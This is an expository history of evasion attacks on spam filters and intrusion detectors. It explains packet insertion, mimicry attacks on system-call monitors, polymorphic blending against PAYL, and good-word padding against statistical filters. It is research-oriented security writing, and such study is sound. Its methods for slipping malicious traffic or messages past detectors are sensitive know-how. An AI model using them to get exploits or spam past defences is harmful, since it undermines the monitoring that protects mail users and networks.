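# Evading classifiers at test time: spam filters, intrusion detectors and the early study of adversarial classification

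## Spam filters, intrusion detectors and what it means to evade them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, here into malicious and legitimate, by a rule derived from examples. An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier accepts it. Spam filters and intrusion detectors were among the first classifiers that people had a steady motive to defeat. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), traces machine-learning research on evasion back to 2004, ten years before deep networks that misread slightly altered pictures drew wide attention to the problem. Attacks on intrusion detectors date from before 2004.

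### How a spam filter scores a message

Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, describes many spam filters as working in two steps. The filter computes a score for how likely a message is to be spam, then compares the score with a threshold. Messages under the threshold go to the inbox, and the rest go to a quarantine folder, which the user rarely or never searches. The filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a malicious input that it accepts, and a false positive is a legitimate input that it blocks. A false positive usually does more harm, since the user may never find the lost message. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, a programmer's account of his own filter, estimated that for most users losing legitimate mail is an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam.

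The classic statistical filter is naive Bayes. From mail that people have already sorted, it counts how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. It then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their probabilities. The independence assumption is false ("free" and "money" keep company), but it reduces learning to counting. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write in effect as

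log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where x is the message and xᵢ is its i-th feature, for instance whether a certain word is present. Each feature contributes a weight, positive if it is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the sum exceeds a threshold that reflects the costs of the two errors. Naive Bayes in this form is a linear classifier, that is, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

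A simple spam filter might score only four words, giving "free" +2.0, "pills" +2.9, "meeting" −1.5 and "thesis" −1.0, and block any message that scores above 2.5. It ignores absent words, though a full naive Bayes filter may count a word's absence as evidence too. A message with "free" and "pills" scores 4.9, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "thesis", perhaps in a line at the bottom, the score drops to 2.4 and the message passes, with the advertisement as legible as before. Adding only one of the words would leave the score too high, at 3.4 or 3.9. The same filter would wrongly block a pharmacist's note that contains "pills" but none of the other three words, because the note scores 2.9.

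If the weights are natural logarithms, and spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, a score of 2.4 still means a 91.7% probability of spam. The threshold is set at 92.4% to limit false positives, which lets spammers evade the filter with messages that are still probably spam.

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built one of the first naive Bayes filters and blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. They trained the filter on 1,538 messages, kept the 500 most informative features, and tested it on 251 messages that had arrived later. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, but 2.9% of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Accurate probabilities would have kept that figure to about 0.1% at most, so the filter's estimates were too high. Sahami and colleagues themselves distrusted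 the estimates because of the independence assumption. When they added hand-made features, such as certain phrases and the type of the sender's domain, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail in the test.

Later filters differ in detail. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five versions of the method, a variety that the anti-spam literature did not always acknowledge. Graham's filter combines only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from one half. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes SpamBayes, which combines the word scores with a statistical test and has two thresholds, so that it can label a message "unsure". All of these filters let words typical of legitimate mail offset words typical of spam. Graham counted this as a strength, because an otherwise ordinary message could then mention sex without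 being quarantined. He also printed a spam that had got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of a friend of his, the kind of words that the spammer in the four-word example includes on purpose.

### Signatures and anomalies

An intrusion detector watches a computer or a network for break-ins. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) says that an expert traditionally wrote the rules defining intrusions and normal behaviour. A signature-based detector holds patterns of known attacks, such as a string of bytes in a worm's packets, and raises an alarm when traffic matches one. Some systems derive the patterns themselves. Autograph, a worm detector discussed in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), first picks out machines that scan the network as infected machines do, then infers blocking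 rules from the traffic those machines send.

An anomaly-based detector models normal activity and flags whatever does not fit the model. In a simple version that Barreno and colleagues described in 2006, each event is a point in space and counts as normal if it lies within a fixed distance of the mean of the training data. Another anomaly-based detector, stide, monitors programs. It examines short runs of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and flags runs that never occurred in normal operation.

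A signature detector tends to miss an attack that nobody has seen before. An anomaly detector may catch it, but may also raise alarms over harmless activity that is new. An attacker can evade a signature detector by avoiding known patterns, but to evade an anomaly detector they have to make the intrusion look like normal activity, which researchers call a mimicry attack. A statistical spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, so a spammer can try to evade it by disguising words typical of spam, such as "pills", or by adding words typical of legitimate mail, such as "meeting".

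### Why a reacting attacker is not ordinary drift

Training normally relies on stationarity, the assumption that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A low error on old mail implies a low error on new mail only if this assumption holds. The usual tests rely on it too. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on part of a collection and tests on the rest, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that both parts follow the same distribution by construction.

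Data also change for reasons unrelated to an attack. For example, the word "thesis" disappears from a student's mail after she finishes her degree. Researchers call this concept drift, and a filter can follow it by retraining on recent messages. Dalvi and colleagues explain that this is not enough against a spammer, because methods for concept drift let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues expressed this dependence on the classifier by writing the test distribution as P_E = A_E(X, f), where X is the training data, f is the trained classifier and A_E is a procedure that the attacker chooses.

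In the four-word filter, "meeting" has a negative weight because spammers had no reason to write it. Once the filter is in use, they can add the word to help their spam get through. If the defender retrains on this altered spam, the weight of "meeting" moves towards zero, the filter becomes more likely to block some legitimate mail, and the spammer looks for another word.

Testing a spam filter on mail that arrived after its training mail can still miss how spammers respond to the filter. Sahami and colleagues tested theirs this way, which allowed for some drift in the mail, but no spammer yet had a reason to react to their filter. One of their useful signs was that most junk arrived at night, and a sender can easily change the hour once a filter uses it.

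Graham was more hopeful about retraining. He argued that Bayesian filters evolve with the spam, since a disguised spelling soon becomes stronger evidence than the plain word, and that spammers could win only by making their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail. Evading a filter takes less than that. The doctored message in the example only has to score 2.5 or less, and a person can still easily tell it from a note about a thesis. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues wrote that spammers had soon learned to fool naive Bayes by inserting innocent words and breaking up guilty ones.

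### Evasion, poisoning and the Barreno taxonomy

The spammer in the example changes the message and leaves the filter's weights alone. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the data the classifier learns from, so that it learns the wrong weights. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that checks single words. If the filter retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may later let the sales pitch through.

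The distinction is one of three in the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and extended in 2010. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. The second, security violation, separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted. An availability attack makes the system useless to its owners: the 2006 paper had in mind a mass of errors of both kinds, while the 2010 paper put the weight on false positives. Spam supplies an example of each combination:

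| Influence | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Disguise a spam message until the filter accepts it | Forge a victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |
| Causative | Send harmless mail with the words of a coming campaign, so that the retrained filter accepts the campaign | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |

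The third property, specificity, is a matter of degree. A targeted attacker needs to get one particular message or intrusion through, while an indiscriminate attacker will accept any that succeeds. The indiscriminate attacker has the easier job, because a wide search may find a weak spot that the targeted attacker cannot use. Huang and colleagues later added privacy as another type of security violation, covering attacks that extract confidential information from the learner.

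In these terms, evasion is an exploratory integrity attack. The word "exploratory" is slightly misleading, since an attacker with enough prior knowledge doesn't need to probe the classifier. False negatives can also come from poisoning, in which the attacker changes the detector by interfering with its training. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who injects extra traffic into a network while an anomaly detector is training, so that the detector later overlooks a flood of traffic meant to knock out a service.

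### What the attacker knows

How easily an attacker can evade a classifier depends on what the attacker knows, which Biggio and Roli divide into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In the small filter, the features are the four words, and the parameters are their weights and the threshold. A spammer who knows all of this can calculate by hand the smallest change that will evade the filter. One who knows the features and the algorithm but not the weights can collect similar mail, train a surrogate classifier on it and test changes there before sending anything. Biggio and colleagues list feedback separately. A spammer with an account behind the filter can send messages to it and see which ones arrive, and each trial is a membership query.

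Experiments that assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier estimate the worst case for the defender. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised earlier work for treating this as the normal case. Assuming that the attacker knows nothing is hardly more realistic. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and must have some idea of which features it uses, or no change would have any effect.

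Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice in assuming that attackers know the algorithm, and they doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much. They also noted that a detector shared by many organisations can learn from new attacks sooner, but an attacker can get a copy and test intrusions against it in private. Graham preferred a separate filter for every user for a similar reason, since a message tuned to one person's word probabilities may fail against another's. However, each separate filter has less data to learn from.

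### Feature values and things that must still work

The four-word filter represents a message as a row of four ones and zeros, and evasion turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The spammer has to make that change in an actual message, which is easy here because anybody can type two more words. Deleting "pills" would lower the score to 2.0, but the message would no longer sell pills. Writing "pi11s" lowers the score equally, because the filter ignores unknown words, and most readers will still understand it. An attacker therefore has to weigh both the effort of a change and any damage it does to the purpose of the message or exploit. Spam must carry a payload, as Cormack notes, such as an advertisement or a link on which somebody then acts, so a disguise that ruins the payload fails even if the message gets past the filter.

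This step is harder with programs and network traffic, because an altered exploit must remain a valid program and still break in. Biggio and colleagues add that some features are correlated, so an attacker cannot change one without changing others. Barreno and colleagues note that the target's address is hard to fake, while some parts of a web request are easy to fake, and that routers may alter packets in transit. Adding code that never runs can change the output of a detector that analyzes a program's text, but it doesn't affect one that monitors the program's behavior as it runs.

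An experiment that edits only feature values finds a point that the classifier would accept, but it does not show that any working exploit or readable message corresponds to that point.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

One successful attack on a working detector is enough to show that evasion is possible in practice, provided the exploit still runs after being altered to avoid detection. It does not show how common such attacks are. Experiments on mail collections can measure how many words must be added to spam to evade a filter, and what share of spam then passes. The mail in a collection does not react to the filter, so the experimenter has to make the changes a spammer would make.

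Mathematical studies of evasion derive results from stated assumptions about costs and knowledge, and those results are only as good as the assumptions. Some use game theory, which Dalvi and colleagues first applied to a spammer and a naive Bayes filter in 2004, to work out the best replies of two players whose costs are known. Others study query complexity by counting the membership queries an attacker needs. Experiments with multiple classifier systems, which combine the outputs of several classifiers, test whether a defence increases the hardness of evasion, meaning the effort an attacker needs, but their results apply only to the attacks tested.

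Gradient attacks follow the slope of a classifier's score to find the changes that lower the score fastest. Researchers use them to test whether classifiers more complex than a weighted sum are any safer, and they connect this older work with adversarial examples in deep networks. None of these methods shows what spammers and intruders do in practice. Finding that out requires observing deployed filters, though the records will omit successful attacks that nobody noticed.

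## Attacks demonstrated on intrusion detectors, 1998 to 2006

### One stream of packets, two readings

A network intrusion detector copies packets and uses them to predict what the receiving computer will do. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that this prediction can be wrong even when the detector has the right signature. Their test case was a known attack on web servers, the request "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", which signature detectors of the time recognised by the string "phf".

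If the detector accepts packets that the web server discards, the attacker can use them to scatter meaningless characters through the request. The detector reassembles something like "GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetecttthisforme?", finds no "phf" in it and raises no alarm, while the server receives the working request. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion and kept the word "evasion" for the opposite case, in which the server accepts packets that the detector discards. The attacker puts some of the characters that would reveal the attack in such packets, and the detector is left with a fragment such as "GET /gin/f". Both are evasion attacks in the wider sense.

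Some differences in how the detector and the server handled packets came from bugs. For example, a detector that doesn't verify checksums, which are used to spot damaged packets, will accept packets that the server discards. Other differences are harder to fix. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router drops the packet when the counter runs out, so a packet can reach the detector but expire before it reaches the server. Internet protocols also let a sender split a packet into fragments, which may overlap and contain different data where they do. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux let later data overwrite it in some cases. Without information about the server's operating system, a detector cannot determine which text the server put together.

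Ptacek and Newsham tried 27 variations of the request on four popular products, using a FreeBSD machine as the target to show how a real host would handle the same packets. All four products recognised the attack when it arrived in one packet or one character at a time. None recognised it in any of the fragmentation tests run on them, even when the fragments arrived in order and without overlaps. SessionWall-3 correctly rejected packets with bad checksums that two of the others accepted, but it lost track of the connection when the attacker mixed in false requests to open it.

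The researchers warned against scoring the products by how many tests they failed, because one bug could cause a whole group of failures. The fragmentation results are an example, since a product that cannot handle fragments at all fails every such test. The researchers could reach NetRanger, one of the four products, only over the internet, at an organisation that already used it, and had to skip several tests. Another, NFR, was a test version of a general monitoring tool. Still, the demonstration is unusually complete, because the detectors were products on sale and the target machine received the whole request in the fragmentation tests.

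### Detectors that learn a program's habits

A detector that runs on the protected machine doesn't have to guess what happens there, because the operating system reports what each program does. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed defining normal behaviour by short sequences of system calls. During training, the detector slides a window, typically six calls long, along the record of calls and stores every sequence it finds. Later it counts the sequences that are missing from this database. The first experiments detected several common intrusions through sendmail, which handles mail, and lpr, which handles printing. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) collected normal sequences both by deliberately exercising a program's functions and by recording its use in a live environment.

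A mail program that edits the password file and starts listening for network connections will probably produce sequences of system calls that it never produced in training. Stide detects attacks by looking for such unfamiliar sequences. A related detector, pH, also responds to an attack by slowing the program down, and the delay grows as unfamiliar sequences accumulate.

However, these detectors record only which calls a program makes, not whether they succeed or what their arguments are. Opening a shared library therefore looks the same as opening the password file.

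### Do the two sets overlap?

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, used these gaps to develop a general method for finding mimicry attacks. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can approximate its database by training a copy on a similar machine, and can take control of the program without making system calls that reveal the attack. The last assumption is fairly realistic because a buffer overflow, in which excess input overwrites a program's memory and redirects it, involves no system call by itself. Detectors of this type can therefore pick up only what the intruder does afterwards.

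The method compares A, the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts, with M, the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when some sequence belongs to both sets.

A toy detector shows how harmless calls can create an overlap. It covers four calls, *open*, *read*, *write* and *run*, where *run* starts another program, and it checks pairs of neighbouring calls instead of windows of six. The monitored program keeps a log. In training it opens a file, reads one or more times, writes, and starts again, so the database holds four pairs: open–read, read–read, read–write and write–open.

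An intruder takes over the program just after a *write* and wants to add an account to the password file, which requires an *open* followed by a *write*. The pair *open, write* is not in the database, so the detector would raise an alarm. But if the intruder inserts a *read* that fetches zero bytes, the sequence becomes *open, read, write*. Every pair is then in the database, and the change to the password file is the same. Both sequences are in M, but only the longer one is in A.

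Now suppose the intruder wants to start a command shell, from which they could type further instructions. This requires the call *run*, which is not in any stored pair, so any sequence containing it sets off the alarm, however many harmless calls surround it. A and M therefore do not overlap for this goal, and the intruder must settle for a different one.

For a malicious sequence m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, Wagner and Soto write the padded versions as

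M = N\* m₁ N\* m₂ N\* … N\* mₙ N\*

where N is the set of calls that the attacker can make harmless and N\* stands for any number of them, including none. They found that N includes nearly every system call, because a call with an invalid argument usually fails without doing anything, and the detectors they knew of ignored the failure. A few calls are exceptions, such as the one that ends the program.

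A computer can quickly test whether A and M overlap. A detector with windows of six needs only the last five calls to check the next one, so a finite-state machine, which moves between a limited number of states, can represent A. Another can represent M. The search program combines the two machines and looks for a path that completes the attack without reaching the alarm state. The search time grows only polynomially with the size of the machines, and in the experiments it was less than a second.

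### From a shell to a password file

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH because it was the only such detector they could find with downloadable source code. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from wuftpd, a file-transfer server, and confirmed that it detected a published exploit against that server. The exploit made 15 system calls, the last of which started a shell with full privileges.

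The first search found no overlap. No path through the training data reached three of the exploit's calls, including the one that started the shell, as with *run* in the toy detector. So the researchers changed the exploit by hand to add an account with full privileges to the password file, which took eight essential calls. The search program fitted these into a sequence of more than 130 calls with no unfamiliar windows. pH tolerates a few unfamiliar windows before it reacts strongly, but even a stricter threshold would not have stopped this attack.

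Wagner and Soto write in their introduction that they turned the exploit into one that works undetected, but their list of shortcomings admits that they never built the sequence into an exploit or ran it on a machine guarded by pH. They ran it through stide, which is stricter than pH about what it accepts, and found no mismatches. This is good evidence that the sequence belongs to A. The claim that it belongs to M, and would add the account, rests on plausible reasoning about what each call does. This is a weaker demonstration than the fragmented web request, which arrived intact on a real machine.

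The experiment provides even less evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Finding the sequence took a few hours once the software existed, but the researchers had trained the database themselves and did not test how well an outsider could predict it. They also did not estimate how many vulnerabilities give an intruder enough control to run such a long sequence. They tried one exploit on one server, under one configuration of one operating system, and concluded that this showed a risk existed but did not measure its size. The detector did limit the intruder somewhat, who lost the interactive shell and had to decide in advance what to do.

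Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar result. They looked for weaknesses in stide, then altered common exploits to use them. Any detector with a fixed window has a blind spot. If it checks six calls at a time, it cannot detect that a sequence of seven is new when both six-call sequences inside it are familiar. Wagner and Soto considered the two sets of findings consistent. Because two groups succeeded with different methods, the evasion is less likely to have depended on one lucky choice of exploit, although both groups attacked the same family of detectors.

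One remedy would be to record arguments and error codes as well, so that the detector could tell a failed call from a successful one. Wagner and Soto recommended this and a smaller, more precise database, but tested neither.

### Blending in with byte frequencies

Network detectors can also learn what is normal. PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo (2004) introduced in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the contents of packets sent to a given service. It stores the average frequency of each value and its standard deviation, with separate profiles for different packet lengths. The score of a new packet P is in effect

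score(P) = Σᵢ |f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| / (σ(xᵢ) + α)

where f̂(xᵢ) is the frequency of byte value xᵢ in the packet, f(xᵢ) its average frequency in training, σ(xᵢ) its standard deviation, and α a small constant that prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Web requests consist mainly of printable characters, while the machine code in an exploit uses many other byte values, so an ordinary exploit scores high. A more detailed version counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

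PAYL could catch polymorphic attacks that signatures missed. Such an attack encrypts its code differently each time and carries a small program to decrypt it, so its copies share no fixed pattern for a signature to match. PAYL could still detect them because they didn't look like normal traffic. Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee (2004), in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, designed a worm that imitates the traffic around it. They tested it on three anomaly detectors, including PAYL, and none detected it reliably.

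Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) studied the idea more systematically in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. Their attacker already controls a computer that exchanges traffic with the target, and knows which detector the target uses. The attacker uses this traffic to build an approximate copy of the detector's profile of normal traffic. The attacker then uses a reversible table to replace the bytes of the attack code with bytes common in normal traffic, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences.

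Once the table is fixed, it is easy to calculate the least padding needed to match normal single-byte frequencies exactly. Suppose normal traffic consists of 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*, and the encoded attack has 10 *a*, 4 *b* and 6 *c*. The most overused letter is *c*, which makes up 30% of the attack, 1.5 times its normal share. The packet must grow by the same factor, from 20 letters to 30. Adding five *a* and five *b* brings the counts to 15, 9 and 6, which match the normal proportions. A good table keeps the largest overuse small, so that the attack needs little padding. The attacker also has to allow for the bytes that the decryption program and the table take up in the packets.

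Fogla and colleagues collected 15 days of web traffic at their university department. They trained PAYL on 14 days, more than four million packets, and let the attacker learn from the remaining day. The attack exploited a known flaw in Windows Media Services. They used CLET as a baseline, a public tool that pads an attack towards normal byte frequencies but does not substitute the bytes of its code. They set PAYL's alarm threshold low enough to catch every attack CLET produced, and the blended attacks scored well below it. The attacker's profile of normal traffic settled after 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs.

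They also asked what would happen if the defender lowered the threshold and accepted more false positives. The table gives the smallest number of packets the attacker could spread the attack across and still evade PAYL, using the better of two substitution schemes. Each cell gives the figure for single bytes first, then the one for byte pairs.

| Share of normal packets flagged | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
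|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Even a detector that flagged a tenth of all normal packets, far too many to investigate, missed an attack spread over a few large packets. The pair version of PAYL forced the attacker to use more packets in three of the twelve cells and allowed fewer in four, which hardly supports Fogla and colleagues' judgement that it was marginally better at detecting attacks. The blended packets scored higher on pairs, but normal traffic also varied more, so the defender had to raise the threshold.

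These results measure the scores that PAYL gave to packets, not the number of servers compromised. They apply to the first version of PAYL; Fogla and colleagues expected the attack to work on a later version too, but did not test it. They also acknowledged that detectors that look for executable code inside packets might catch a blended attack. The evasion needed few packets, but it assumed that the attacker already had a foothold near the target and knew which detector protected it. The experiment did not measure how hard it would be to gain either advantage.

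### Why computational hardness protected so little

Finding a perfect disguise for an attack can be very hard. Suppose that the attacker must replace each byte value with one fixed value, and that every pair of neighbouring bytes in the result must occur somewhere in normal traffic. One can draw the attack as a graph, with a point for each byte value and an arrow for each pair of neighbouring bytes, and draw normal traffic the same way. The attacker has to fit the first graph inside the second. Fogla and colleagues used this connection to prove the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In *Evading network anomaly detection systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) put blending attacks in a more general framework and showed that matching a normal profile optimally is also NP-complete.

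An attacker may evade the detector despite this result, because a disguise only needs to score below the threshold, and even one far from optimal can do that. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that a particular exploit is hard to hide in a particular department's web traffic.

The attacks in the table on the pair version of PAYL used a greedy method. It matches the most common pairs in the attack with the most common pairs in normal traffic, as far as its earlier choices allow, and never revises those choices. Some of the resulting pairs may never occur in normal traffic, but PAYL adds up deviations over a whole packet, so a few strange pairs may not push the score over the threshold. Fogla and Lee went further. They translated the problem into standard forms for which good solvers exist, and offered a hill-climbing method, which improves a disguise step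 by step. The attacker can also avoid the original restriction by using several bytes to encode one. Such a code can avoid unfamiliar pairs altogether, but it makes the attack much longer.

To rely on hardness, a defender would have to show that even an adequate disguise is hard to find for typical attacks, and neither proof does that. Fogla and colleagues instead suggested keeping the attacker ignorant of the profile. The detector would count pairs of bytes a certain distance apart, with the distance chosen at random during training, and would combine several models with different distances. The attacker would have to guess every distance and satisfy all the models at once, but the detector's complexity would grow in proportion to the number of models. Later researchers built ensembles of one-class classifiers, which learn from normal traffic alone, to resist blending, and the designers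 of a detector called Anagram kept a random part of its model secret.

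## Experiments with added and disguised words in spam

Padding works against spam filters as well as against PAYL. Starting in 2004, researchers measured how much padding a spammer needs, mostly by adding words to stored messages. They kept the filter and the rest of each message the same, so any drop in detection came from the added words.

### Random words and words learned from feedback

Graham argued in December 2002 that padding spam with extra words would fail, because a spammer would need words especially common in one recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work, and would have no way of finding them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, described a 2004 test of this on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter he had written. He added random words to a short spam, and POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages.

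He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message. A web bug is an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, which shows the sender that the message has been opened. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with a fixed number of random words in each, and trained an "evil" filter on what got through. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile. He considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to learn the words for one person, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

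An easier way to find such words was to look near the recipient's address on the web. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that around 40% of the uncommon words near his own address were "pure ham", ham being the programmers' name for legitimate mail. Graham was right about random words, but spammers can sometimes find a recipient's innocent words.

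### Common words against two filters

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested whether adding common English words to spam would work better than adding random ones when the attacker gets no feedback from the filter. They drew 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, trained SpamBayes on all of them, and trained a second filter, CRM114, only on the messages it misclassified. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions of one short advertisement for a spyware remover. The table gives the SpamBayes verdicts in the order blocked / unsure / accepted.

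| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

CRM114 accepted none of the altered messages. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, but that is true only if a message rated "unsure" counts as having got past the filter.

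The thousands of test messages were all made from one original spam message, so the results show how much the choice of words matters but very little about how well other spam would evade the filters. The original also had almost no header, and critics pointed out that most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. After Wittel and Wu added the original to the training mail, SpamBayes accepted 735 of the versions with 100 common words, down from 943, and still accepted all of the versions with 200.

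SpamBayes developers discussed the result on their mailing list. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, disliked the apparent choice to train on every message. He repeated the common-word test with a similar collection, and SpamBayes accepted 319 of 1,000 versions with 50 added words and 781 with 100. However, the filter gave Meyer's unaltered message a spam score of only 0.93, against 1.0 for Wittel and Wu's, so his needed a smaller drop in score to be accepted. Epler (2004), on the same list, looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter's records. Some were strong signs of spam, and few were more than weak signs of legitimate mail. Common words may therefore work better against a filter trained on pooled mail than against one person's filter.

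### Why a few strong words are enough

In the four-word filter, the message with "free" and "pills" scores 4.9 and has to lose 2.4 points to pass. Adding "meeting" and "thesis" removes 2.5. If the filter also included many everyday words, each with a weight of −0.05, the spammer would need 48 of them to lower the score by 2.4. Words taken blindly from a dictionary could raise the score, because some would have positive weights.

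Repeating a single strong word may be enough to evade a filter that counts repetitions. SpamBayes counts a word only once per message, but POPFile counts every occurrence. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) used this to get spam delivered. If the four-word filter worked like POPFile, writing "meeting" twice would lower the score to 1.9.

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how unevenly real filters distribute their weights. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but sets all its weights together to best predict the labels of the training mail. The mail came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their messages. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 that other users received in the first week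 of May. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, which is far too much for a real inbox, though part of that figure came from users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. On this scale, "meeting" in the four-word filter would weigh about −0.63 if the spam with "free" and "pills" were the median. The strongest legitimate word in the maximum-entropy filter also weighed −0.63, while the strongest in naive Bayes weighed only −0.13. The average negative weights were nearly equal, at −0.023 and −0.024, so a spammer using average legitimate words would need a little over 40 against either filter.

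The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it relied on a few heavily weighted words and was easier to evade once a spammer knew them. After it was retrained with a stronger preference for small weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Later researchers tried more deliberately to spread the weight over many features.

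### Guessing and probing

A spammer without access to the filter has to guess which words most strongly suggest legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters. They repeated Graham-Cumming's explanation that most mail was by then spam, and much of it already contained random words. The effect of random words therefore depends partly on what earlier spammers put in the messages used to train the filter. Wittel and Wu had also suggested that different training mail might explain why SpamBayes did so badly.

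Words that are frequent in ordinary English did better, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words much more frequent in a public collection of English than in spam. Lowd and Meek tried collections of news articles, written English, spoken English and postings from Usenet discussion groups, and took their spam from a public archive.

Lowd and Meek's summary, that 150 words or fewer get half of blocked spam past either filter, assumes that the spammer picks the right source of words for each filter, which is hard to do without feedback. With words from news articles, it took 112 to get past naive Bayes but 735 to get past maximum entropy. With words from Usenet, the figures were 257 and 149. The best single source for both filters was spoken English, at 159 and 256 words. Lowd and Meek estimated all these figures from the filters' weights rather than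 by padding and resending messages.

An attacker who can send test messages does much better. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with a legitimate message and a spam message, and makes the legitimate one more like the spam, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. This produces a message just over the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that makes the filter accept it is a good word.

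In the four-word filter, the message might end up as "pills" alone, with a score of 2.9. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.4 and adding "thesis" lowers it to 1.9. The filter accepts both messages, so the attacker learns that both words lower the score. To learn which lowers it more, the attacker first adds a mildly suspicious word. If "offer" weighs +0.9, "pills offer" scores 3.8. Adding "meeting" lowers this to 2.3, which passes, but adding "thesis" lowers it only to 2.8, which does not.

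The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam accepted, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the best source for each filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Probing, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Probing, strongest words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

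Whether the shorter list is worth the extra tests depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million spams past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Other researchers have studied how many queries an attacker needs in general.

### Retraining on attacked mail

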